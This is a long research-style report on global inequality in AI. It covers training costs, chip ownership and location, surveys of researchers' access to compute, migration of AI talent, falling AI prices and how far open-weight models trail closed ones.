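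The cost of the most expensive known training runs has grown more slowly than either rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost data up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, roughly doubling each year, to hundreds of millions of dollars. One reason is that companies have not always made their next model bigger. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. Companies also disclose less than they used to, so there may be larger runs whose cost outsiders have not been able to estimate.

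### Experiments, staff and failed runs

Before the final training run, which produces the model that customers use, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute in total as the final run alone. More recent figures, which cover a company's total annual spending on research and development (R&D) compute, suggest a much larger multiple.

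Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
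| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total for OpenAI is less certain than the other two. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents for investors, which included a projection for the last months of the year, and had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the OpenAI figures, the estimate assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. For MiniMax, one video model accounts for about 40 percent of the training costs, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Even so, final runs are a small part of the total at all three companies. If xAI's spending followed the same pattern, a final run of $490 million would imply R&D compute spending of $2 billion to $5 billion.

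Staff are the other large expense. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost, and electricity 2 to 6 percent. The Chinese firms spent relatively less on staff. MiniMax, for example, spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

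Suppose a low-income country has 20 million people and an income of $1,000 per person, and spends 0.5 percent of that income on research of all kinds. Its research budget is $100 million a year, so paying for Grok 4's final training run would take the whole budget for almost five years, leaving nothing for research on crops or malaria. A lower-middle-income country with 50 million people, an income of $4,000 per person and 1 percent spent on research would have $2 billion a year. It could pay for the run with a quarter of one year's budget, but paying for OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute would take its whole budget for two and a half years.

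The second country could, however, afford to do what MiniMax did, since the company's R&D compute for a year cost about 7 percent of that $2 billion. Companies behind the frontier can save money by learning which ideas have already worked elsewhere, and some also train their models on the output of better ones. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Denain and Wu point out that three companies are too few to show how much followers save. MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute budget on final training runs than OpenAI did, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's.

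### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. No public register of chips exists, so these figures are inferences. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the method:

1. Estimate how many AI chips each maker has sold, using its reported revenue, its comments to investors, analysts' research and press reports. The data cover Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei.
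2. Convert the chips into H100-equivalents, by dividing each chip's top speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million.
3. Divide the chips among buyers, using company disclosures and reports of large purchases.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and report the middle result with a range around it.

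The third step is the weakest, because chipmakers rarely disclose how much each customer bought. Epoch AI knows least about the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales before 2024 and Oracle's before 2025, so the starting figure of 63 percent is less reliable than the later one. An increase is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export rules, so they understate China's share.

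Other problems affect the totals. A chipmaker may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, months before anyone switches the chip on. Some data centres have several owners, and Epoch AI informally assigns each of these to one company. The conversion into H100-equivalents uses speeds from product specifications, but chips with the same top speed can perform very differently on a given task.

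### Who uses the chips

A company may own more or fewer chips than it uses to build and run its leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and rent most of what they need from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Google and Meta own large numbers but use many of them to choose which advertisements and posts to show people, and Google also rents many out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The table shows its estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

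| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The range for OpenAI is based on the data centre electrical capacity that the company has disclosed. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide their chips. The top two could easily be in the reverse order.

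Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share of running chips was therefore 38 percent with the shorter installation time and 51 percent with the longer one. These shares exclude the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add as much as five percentage points.

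So about half of the world's AI compute, and perhaps more, was used for other work, including smaller developers' projects, open-weight models, biology and robotics. A start-up in Nairobi can rent from the same companies as OpenAI, and it needs them to have chips available at a fair price. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* describes two Kenyan firms, Qhala and Amini, whose staff work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then.

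Poorer countries rent little cloud computing so far. According to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress, the United States supplied an estimated 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84 percent of American cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14 percent, lower-middle-income countries 2 percent, and low-income countries almost none.

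### Where the chips are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first worldwide count of countries with AI chips in public clouds. In October 2023 they listed every "region" (a cluster of data centres that customers can choose by location) on the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese. They recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories, 30 of which had at least one region with these chips.

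The study divides the world into three groups. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries have older ones more useful for inference, and "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in a public cloud. If the dividing line is Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, 17 countries and territories were in the North and 13 in the South. China and India were the only developing countries in the North. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were in the South, but so were Switzerland and Taiwan. Most countries were in the Desert.

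A later paper by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu on "compute sovereignty" covers nine cloud companies that hold about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the paper found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suited to training. The Decoder reports 32 countries rather than 33. The rise from 17 countries to 24 suggests that training chips are spreading, although counting three more companies may explain part of the increase.

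Both studies count regions, not chips. The first counted 27 regions in China and 22 in the United States, but none of the Chinese regions offered the H100, which American rules barred from export to China. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret. Experts who spoke to Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, and warned that some regions have so few chips that only a handful of customers can use them at once. The first study also left out Google's own chips and private clusters, where companies such as Meta train models.

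The World Bank measured capacity more directly, though for less specialised facilities. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their own computers. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. High-income countries also produce about 64 percent of world output, so these data centres are only somewhat more concentrated than income. Supercomputers are much more concentrated, with high-income countries holding 97 percent of the capacity of the 500 fastest systems on a public list. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1 percent, although 48 percent of the world's people live there. China's true share is probably higher than the list implies, because some governments deliberately under-report their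 supercomputers.

Cheap electricity alone is unlikely to change this distribution. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) calculate in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than if its electricity price doubled. Investors therefore prefer countries where they can get a site connected quickly.

### Ownership, location and legal control

A government can inspect and tax a data centre on its territory, but another government may have legal power over the company that runs it. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this might matter, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries other than the United States.

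American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these were large and made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects described as serving AI, American companies' share of the value was 56 percent. Chinese companies, which were present in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, operated 8 percent of all projects and accounted for 5 percent of the value. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up only 11 percent of the value.

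These shares are rough because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which account for 36 percent of the total value. They also used money as a stand-in for compute, and their sources include little information about China. A legal claim is also weaker than actual control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and which government can enforce its demands.

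The American share of the world's compute therefore varies a great deal with what researchers count.

| What is counted | How a country gets the credit | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with Nvidia AI chips, 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | Location | 22% |
| Capacity of co-location data centres, 2025 (World Bank) | Location | nearly 40% |
| Value of data centre projects outside the United States (Richardson and colleagues) | Operator's nationality | 48% |
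| Cloud regions with AI chips in the later census (The Decoder) | Provider's nationality | 66% |
| Advanced AI computing clusters, 2025 (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | Location | almost 75% |

The first and last rows both concern location, but the first counts a small region in Ohio the same as a huge one in Virginia. The fourth row shows how far American companies have expanded abroad. Of the 132 AI regions in the later census, American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

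An American company might run a data centre in Kenya with Nvidia chips. The data centre would be Kenyan by location but American by ownership. A Ghanaian start-up that rented the chips to train a language model would own the model but need the American company to keep renting to it. Kenya would get some jobs, taxes and faster connections, but the United States could still restrict which chips the company sends there next.

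### Spending in 2026

The gap in compute is likely to grow in absolute terms because richer countries are adding so much of it. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the country's GDP. Worldwide, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the hyperscalers alone, and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

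A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The low-income country in the earlier example, with 20 million people, has a national income of $20 billion a year. Building one such data centre would take almost two years of that income.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) finds that high-income countries account for 87 percent of notable AI models and 91 percent of venture capital funding, but 17 percent of the world's people. The remaining 13 percent of models includes China's, so other developing countries account for less than that. The count gives a small model that introduced a clever idea the same weight as Grok 4, so training spending could be even more unequally divided.

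### Does the advantage reinforce itself?

In Marciniak's feedback loop, more compute leads to better models, which bring in revenue that buys more compute. If every step works, the leaders pull further ahead, and a firm from a developing country has less chance of joining them each year.

There is good evidence that AI companies buy more compute as their revenue grows. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. It then signed several large contracts for chips, including one to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI reports that by the third quarter Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

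OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If two companies started with 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the total kept tripling each year, their share would reach about 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI thinks the two companies' demand is the most likely reason for the 30 percent rise in rental prices. Everyone else who rents chips also pays the higher price, including the start-ups in Nairobi.

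Until recently, though, investors paid for much of the growth. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Z.ai spent more than eleven times its revenue in the first half of that year. Revenue helps to persuade investors, but a company with few customers can still compete if someone is willing to finance it. Dependence on outside finance also makes the leaders vulnerable. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Continued growth would then depend on borrowing or selling shares.

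The link from compute to better models is less dependable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers think xAI lacked improvements in training methods that other companies had found through experiments. Those experiments also need compute, so Grok 4 shows that a large final training run is not enough, but not that compute is unimportant. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in autonomous programming tasks. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI in 2025 but was catching up with it in revenue.

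A fixed level of compute also becomes easier to reach. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10²⁶ operations, and on current trends about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Newcomers can therefore match last year's leading models at much lower cost, although the leaders have usually built better ones by then.

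Chip supply also limits how fast the leaders can grow. They can now expand faster than the industry by taking chips that others would have used. Once they use most of the world's supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from a base of about $1 trillion. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

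## Surveys of researchers and data on where they work

Several teams have asked researchers how often a lack of compute stops them from doing the work they want to do, and whether something else stops them first. Estimates of training costs and chip ownership don't show this, because most researchers could never pay for a frontier training run, but many of them don't want to do one.

### What American researchers lack

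Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, surveyed people who build or study AI in the United States for *Resource Democratization* (2024). They collected the names of 27,172 authors at American institutions from 20 leading AI conferences and journals, and added 3,894 people with technical AI jobs at companies. In spring and summer 2022 they received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished the survey, 67 percent worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

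Ninety percent of respondents said specialised knowledge or skill had been very or extremely important to their most significant project of the previous five years. Fifty-two percent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 percent of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 percent said they would first hire more people, while about a fifth would first buy compute and a similar share would first collect or clean data. Over the previous two years, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or colleagues than for lack of compute.

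Lack of compute was still a common problem, and 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because of it. But 43 percent had never rejected a project for that reason. Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried more about having enough in future, and the academics among them worried most. Otherwise, academics and industry researchers were about equally concerned. The two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most demanding projects, but academics said more often that their needs had grown faster than their access.

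### How this fits with a compute divide

Researchers can avoid a shortage of compute by choosing projects that need less of it. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such work. Researchers who rule out large models before planning a study won't report that a lack of compute stopped a study.

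The survey also missed people who had never entered the field, because a person needed a paper at a leading venue or a technical job in AI to be on the list. A student who gave up on language models because her college had no GPUs would not be on it. The list left out everyone working outside the United States as well. Fewer than 2 percent of the people on it responded, and people who answer a survey about compute may care about it more than most.

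The survey results describe typical researchers, but the compute divide is widest in the few projects that need the most computing power. The survey is therefore good evidence that most established American researchers found useful work they could do with the resources they had in 2022, but weak evidence about who can compete to build leading models. Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users would be the most eager to take up subsidised compute, which could widen the gap between them and other researchers.

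The survey ended in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the field has changed a great deal since. Respondents expected compute to matter less in future. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that it had driven progress in the past decade, but only 40 percent strongly agreed that it would in the next. Developers have instead multiplied their spending on it. Research on large models has also grown quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 34,000 papers on generative AI in 2024, or 13 percent of all AI papers in computer science.

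One respondent to the 2022 survey asked for an open version of GPT-3. Researchers can now download much better models and study or fine-tune them on a few GPUs. Although building a leading model takes far more compute than it did in 2022, doing research on a capable one takes less, so a repeat of the survey could find either more or less concern about compute.

### What hardware academics have

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academics in April 2024 what computing power they could use for a single experiment. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, most of them PhD students. Respondents had heard of the survey from colleagues or on social media. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the best equipped could use 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 percent could not spread a job over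 several machines. Some waited two or three days for their turn.

Access to compute varied widely even in this small group. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop graphics cards and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share a new cluster, which turned out to have 10,000 H100s. Differences in hardware also weaken the Georgetown comparison of GPU-hours, because academics and firms could report the same number of hours and have very different amounts of compute. An A100 can do more than four times as many operations an hour as an RTX 3090, one of the desktop cards that academics often use.

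Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academic hardware would take to train several published models. They timed a few training steps of each model, then multiplied by the number of steps in its original training run. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Four A100 GPUs would need 41 days with standard settings, or 18 with the most efficient settings. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days.

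A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000, so a well-funded laboratory can train a small model from scratch. This is useful for controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing about the training and observe the effect. Eighteen days on four chips is about 1,700 chip-hours, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a frontier model, took 246 million.

An earlier survey of language-processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), included people in industry. Of the 229 who reported how many GPUs they could use, 62 percent had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 86 percent of all the GPUs reported. Some of the fifteen may have been colleagues reporting the same cluster, which would inflate the total, but the gap between the typical respondent and the best equipped would still be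 very large.

### Researchers and data scientists in Africa

The Science for Africa Foundation, based in Nairobi, asked research institutions to describe their computing facilities in March and April 2026. It received 118 submissions from 28 countries. Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) judged 67 of them complete and consistent enough to use in *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*. They scored each institution from 0 to 3 on its chips, software, connections, energy supply, management and funding, giving the most weight to computing hardware. The average score was 1.2.

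GPUs, ordinary processors, software and internet connections were all among the weakest areas. Institutions reported import restrictions, high prices and slow purchasing procedures, and many had nobody who had run a GPU cluster. Some had a fast connection to the national research network but poor wiring or restrictive firewalls on campus, so buying them chips would achieve little by itself.

The foundation recruited respondents through its mailing lists, partner networks and LinkedIn, so the survey probably missed the least connected institutions, and the true average may be lower. The answers were also self-reported, and institutions that hoped for funding had a reason to stress their needs.

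Individual data scientists appear to have even less computing power. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) analysed usage data on 11,000 members of Zindi, an African network that runs data science competitions. One percent had GPUs at their workplace and 4 percent paid for them in the cloud. The other 95 percent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that limits how long people can use its chips. Tsado and Lee say that an innovator in a rich country can revise a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African counterpart may wait up to six days.

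Lee founded Zindi and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, and both argue for donors to install GPUs in Africa. Many Zindi members may be learners who don't yet need more than a laptop, but few could easily buy their own equipment. GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, reports in *Bridging the new digital divide* that a GPU costs as much as 75 percent of annual GDP per person in Kenya and 69 percent in Senegal.

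### From universities to companies

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and what happened to startups founded by students at those universities. They looked for professors on LinkedIn, partly by searching for the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members at AI conferences, and recorded when a professor added a job at a company.

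Gofman and Jin counted 211 departures, 149 to existing companies and 62 to startups that the professors founded. Seventy of the 211 also kept a university post. The annual number rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. The true total is probably higher, because a check of four universities showed that the LinkedIn search had found only 71 percent of their AI professors.

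To measure the effect on students, they used the equation

ln(1 + Fⱼₜ) = αₜ + θⱼ + βDⱼₜ + φRⱼₜ + εⱼₜ

where Fⱼₜ is the number of people who graduated from university j in year t and later founded an AI startup, and Dⱼₜ is the average share of its AI professors who left each year over a period before they graduated. The terms αₜ and θⱼ remove differences between years and lasting differences between universities, Rⱼₜ is the rank of the computer science department, and εⱼₜ is chance. A negative β means that departures go with fewer founders.

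Departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated had a significant effect. When the departure rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), there were nearly 5 percent fewer founders, and they raised 20 percent less early funding, or $1.66 million less per startup. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, which fits the explanation that students lost teaching, since professors who left later had already taught them. Startups in other areas of information technology were not affected, which makes a general decline at the affected universities less likely.

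The effect on the number of founders is small. The average university in the sample produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5 percent drop is about one fewer founder every 30 years. The professors' own startups also offset some of the loss, raising $23 million each on average in less than two years. But the average university had seven AI professors. A department with only one or two could lose much more from a single departure, though the study does not test this.

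According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), about 70 percent of new AI PhDs now take industry jobs, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. The number of AI faculty has barely grown since 2006, while industry positions have grown eightfold.

This trend has recently reversed, at least for first jobs. According to Stanford HAI's report, industry in the United States and Canada hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who went into academia rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share fell from 77 to 65 percent. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of an exodus from universities. But companies are hiring as many new PhDs as before, and the figures don't show whether senior professors are still leaving. Some of the academic jobs may also be temporary research posts.

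### From country to country

MacroPolo (2020), a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS. It counted the country where researchers earned their first degree as their country of origin. Of the top-tier researchers, 53 percent were working abroad, and more than half of these came from China or India. Only one in ten of those who had studied in the United States had left. IndiaAI, an Indian government website, reported that 12 percent of the top researchers in MacroPolo's tracker had earned their first degree in India and that none worked there.

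Okolo and Raji report that a 2023 update put the share working abroad at 42 percent. China is probably the main reason for the fall. Nearly half of the top researchers now come from China, and more of them choose to work there, according to *China and U.S. in Battle for AI Tech Talent*. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes DeepSeek as staffed entirely by domestic researchers, many of whom had never studied or worked at a foreign university. China's gain therefore comes partly from keeping researchers as well as attracting them back.

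According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the United States was still the leading destination for top-tier AI researchers. People of American or Chinese origin made up 75 percent of those at American institutions, up from 58 percent in 2019. The share from all other countries, including India, therefore fell from 42 to 25 percent.

More recent figures cover a much broader group. The data company Zeki counts people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets, models or inventions. Stanford HAI publishes the figures for net movement (arrivals minus departures) as monthly averages. The table shows the 2025 averages multiplied by 12.

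| Country | AI authors and inventors | Net movement in a year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | +0.1% |
| India | 50,460 | −203 | −0.4% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | +0.2% |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | −0.3% |
| Brazil | 11,100 | −43 | −0.4% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 | +1.1% |

India had the largest net loss of researchers among the countries covered, but the loss was small compared with the number who stayed. This is consistent with the MacroPolo figures, because a country can keep almost all of its AI workers and still lose most of its best-known researchers.

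The American gain has shrunk sharply since its 2022 peak of about 3,900 people a year. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. These figures imply that a year earlier the number was still more than half its 2017 level. Some of the latest drop may reflect people being slow to update the public records that reveal a move.

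American visa policy is one likely cause of the decline in AI researchers moving to the United States. The federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling, and Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall further. In 2024, foreign students earned 67 percent of American master's degrees in fields related to AI software and 55 percent of the PhDs. The visa measures coincided with the sudden drop in arrivals, but net movement had peaked three years earlier, so they cannot explain the whole decline. The effect on a developing country depends on how many of its researchers stay at home and how many choose Britain or the Gulf states instead.

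### Lost teachers or useful networks?

Emigration can harm a poor country by removing people who would have taught students, founded companies or advised the government. It can also help, if emigrants send money home, put colleagues in touch with foreign laboratories and investors, or return with new skills.

There is some evidence that countries are harmed when their AI researchers emigrate. In *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026) describe specialists leaving for better laboratories, steadier funding and higher pay, which leaves relatively few AI professors on the continent. They don't measure the resulting harm. The closest estimate is Gofman and Jin's, which concerns professors who moved to companies and often stayed in the same country. A professor who emigrates is probably harder to replace, and the companies that benefit are also abroad.

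The evidence for networks comes mostly from individual cases. Masakhane, a volunteer project that began in 2018, has created more than 400 models and 20 datasets for African languages and trained over 100 data scientists. It has grown alongside the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African conference. PBR Life Sciences, a company that uses AI to standardise African health records, operates between Lagos and London. Agbeyangi and Lukose report that African researchers write papers with Europeans and Asians more often than with researchers in neighbouring countries. This evidence shows that international ties are useful, but some would exist without emigration because foreign funders also bring researchers together.

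The prospect of a job abroad may also lead more people to study AI than eventually leave. India fits this pattern. It has more workers who list AI skills on their profiles than any other country and sends the most AI researchers abroad, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026). But India's large software industry could equally explain the skills.

Remittances are harder to judge, because trackers record where researchers work but not what they send home. If an engineer from a country with an average income of $1,000 a year earns $200,000 abroad and sends home 5 percent, the family receives $10,000 a year, ten times that average. This could transform the family's life, but it would pay for teaching or a new company only if the family chose to spend it that way.

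China offers the best evidence that a country can start retaining its researchers, but it has large technology companies to employ them and the money to equip them. Okolo and Raji cite research that names Bangalore, São Paulo, Johannesburg and Lagos among the emerging AI hubs, which may in time give emigrants more reason to return. Lelapa AI, an African company that builds language models, says the continent's best people leave to find GPUs and research funding. This is one company's opinion, but if it is right, a shortage of compute is one cause of the shortage of talent. Most researchers in the Georgetown survey named talent as their main problem, and that problem could then be an indirect effect of too little compute.

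## Price and capability tracking: how fast leading AI becomes cheap and open

Countries that lack chips and researchers can still use models others have trained, if the price is low enough. Prices have fallen quickly, and developers that publish their models' weights have usually matched the best closed models within months. Together these trends are the strongest reason to think that people almost everywhere could benefit from AI that only a few firms can afford to build.

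### The price of a given result

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, over three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average, the cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to the 13-fold yearly fall already mentioned.

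One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a newly released OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) could score 75 percent at an average cost of $300 per 1,000 questions. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about 40 cents per 1,000 questions.

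That is roughly an 80-fold fall per year, much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, ranging from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score.

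*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices, using the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers. It draws on 21,024 list prices for text and code models, adjusted for quality using benchmark scores. The prices are per token, which is a word or a piece of one. Adjusted prices fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. At that rate, a service that costs $100 today would cost $36 in two years, compared with about 60 cents at Epoch AI's rate.

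The two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of getting a fixed result, so their figure also falls when a model needs fewer tokens to answer. Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market. This may not explain all of the difference between their findings, because even the lowest price per token among fairly capable models fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level of capability. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, too few to test that study's result.

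Almost all the decline in Zhu's index came in the months when new models appeared, such as DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 and GPT-5 nano that September. The price of any one model hardly changed. A business in Accra would therefore have saved little unless it kept switching to newer models, and switching takes time and skilled staff. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Both estimates depend on benchmarks, and a model can do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions. Zhu could check nine benchmarks for this and found signs consistent with it in six. If cheap models have gained more from such leaks than expensive ones, they are less capable for their price than their scores indicate. Investor subsidies may also account for some of the fall in prices, since Anthropic and other developers have spent far more than they earned and could raise prices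 if investors stopped covering the losses.

AI bills can rise even when prices fall. IMD (2026), a Swiss business school, gives the example of a unit of AI work that falls in price from $1 to 10 cents while the job it does grows from one unit to 50, which raises the bill from $1 to $5. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 of its engineers began to use a coding agent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the newest models rose. Users who always need the best model therefore benefit less from falling prices than users with a fixed task, such as sorting complaints to a water company.

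### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he recorded the date it became available and its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. He then found the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score.

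| Open-weight model | Days behind when released |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model, so it depends partly on the date of measurement. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

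Other researchers have measured the lag with different tests. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the time a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

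| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Computer security (Barry) | 6–7 months |
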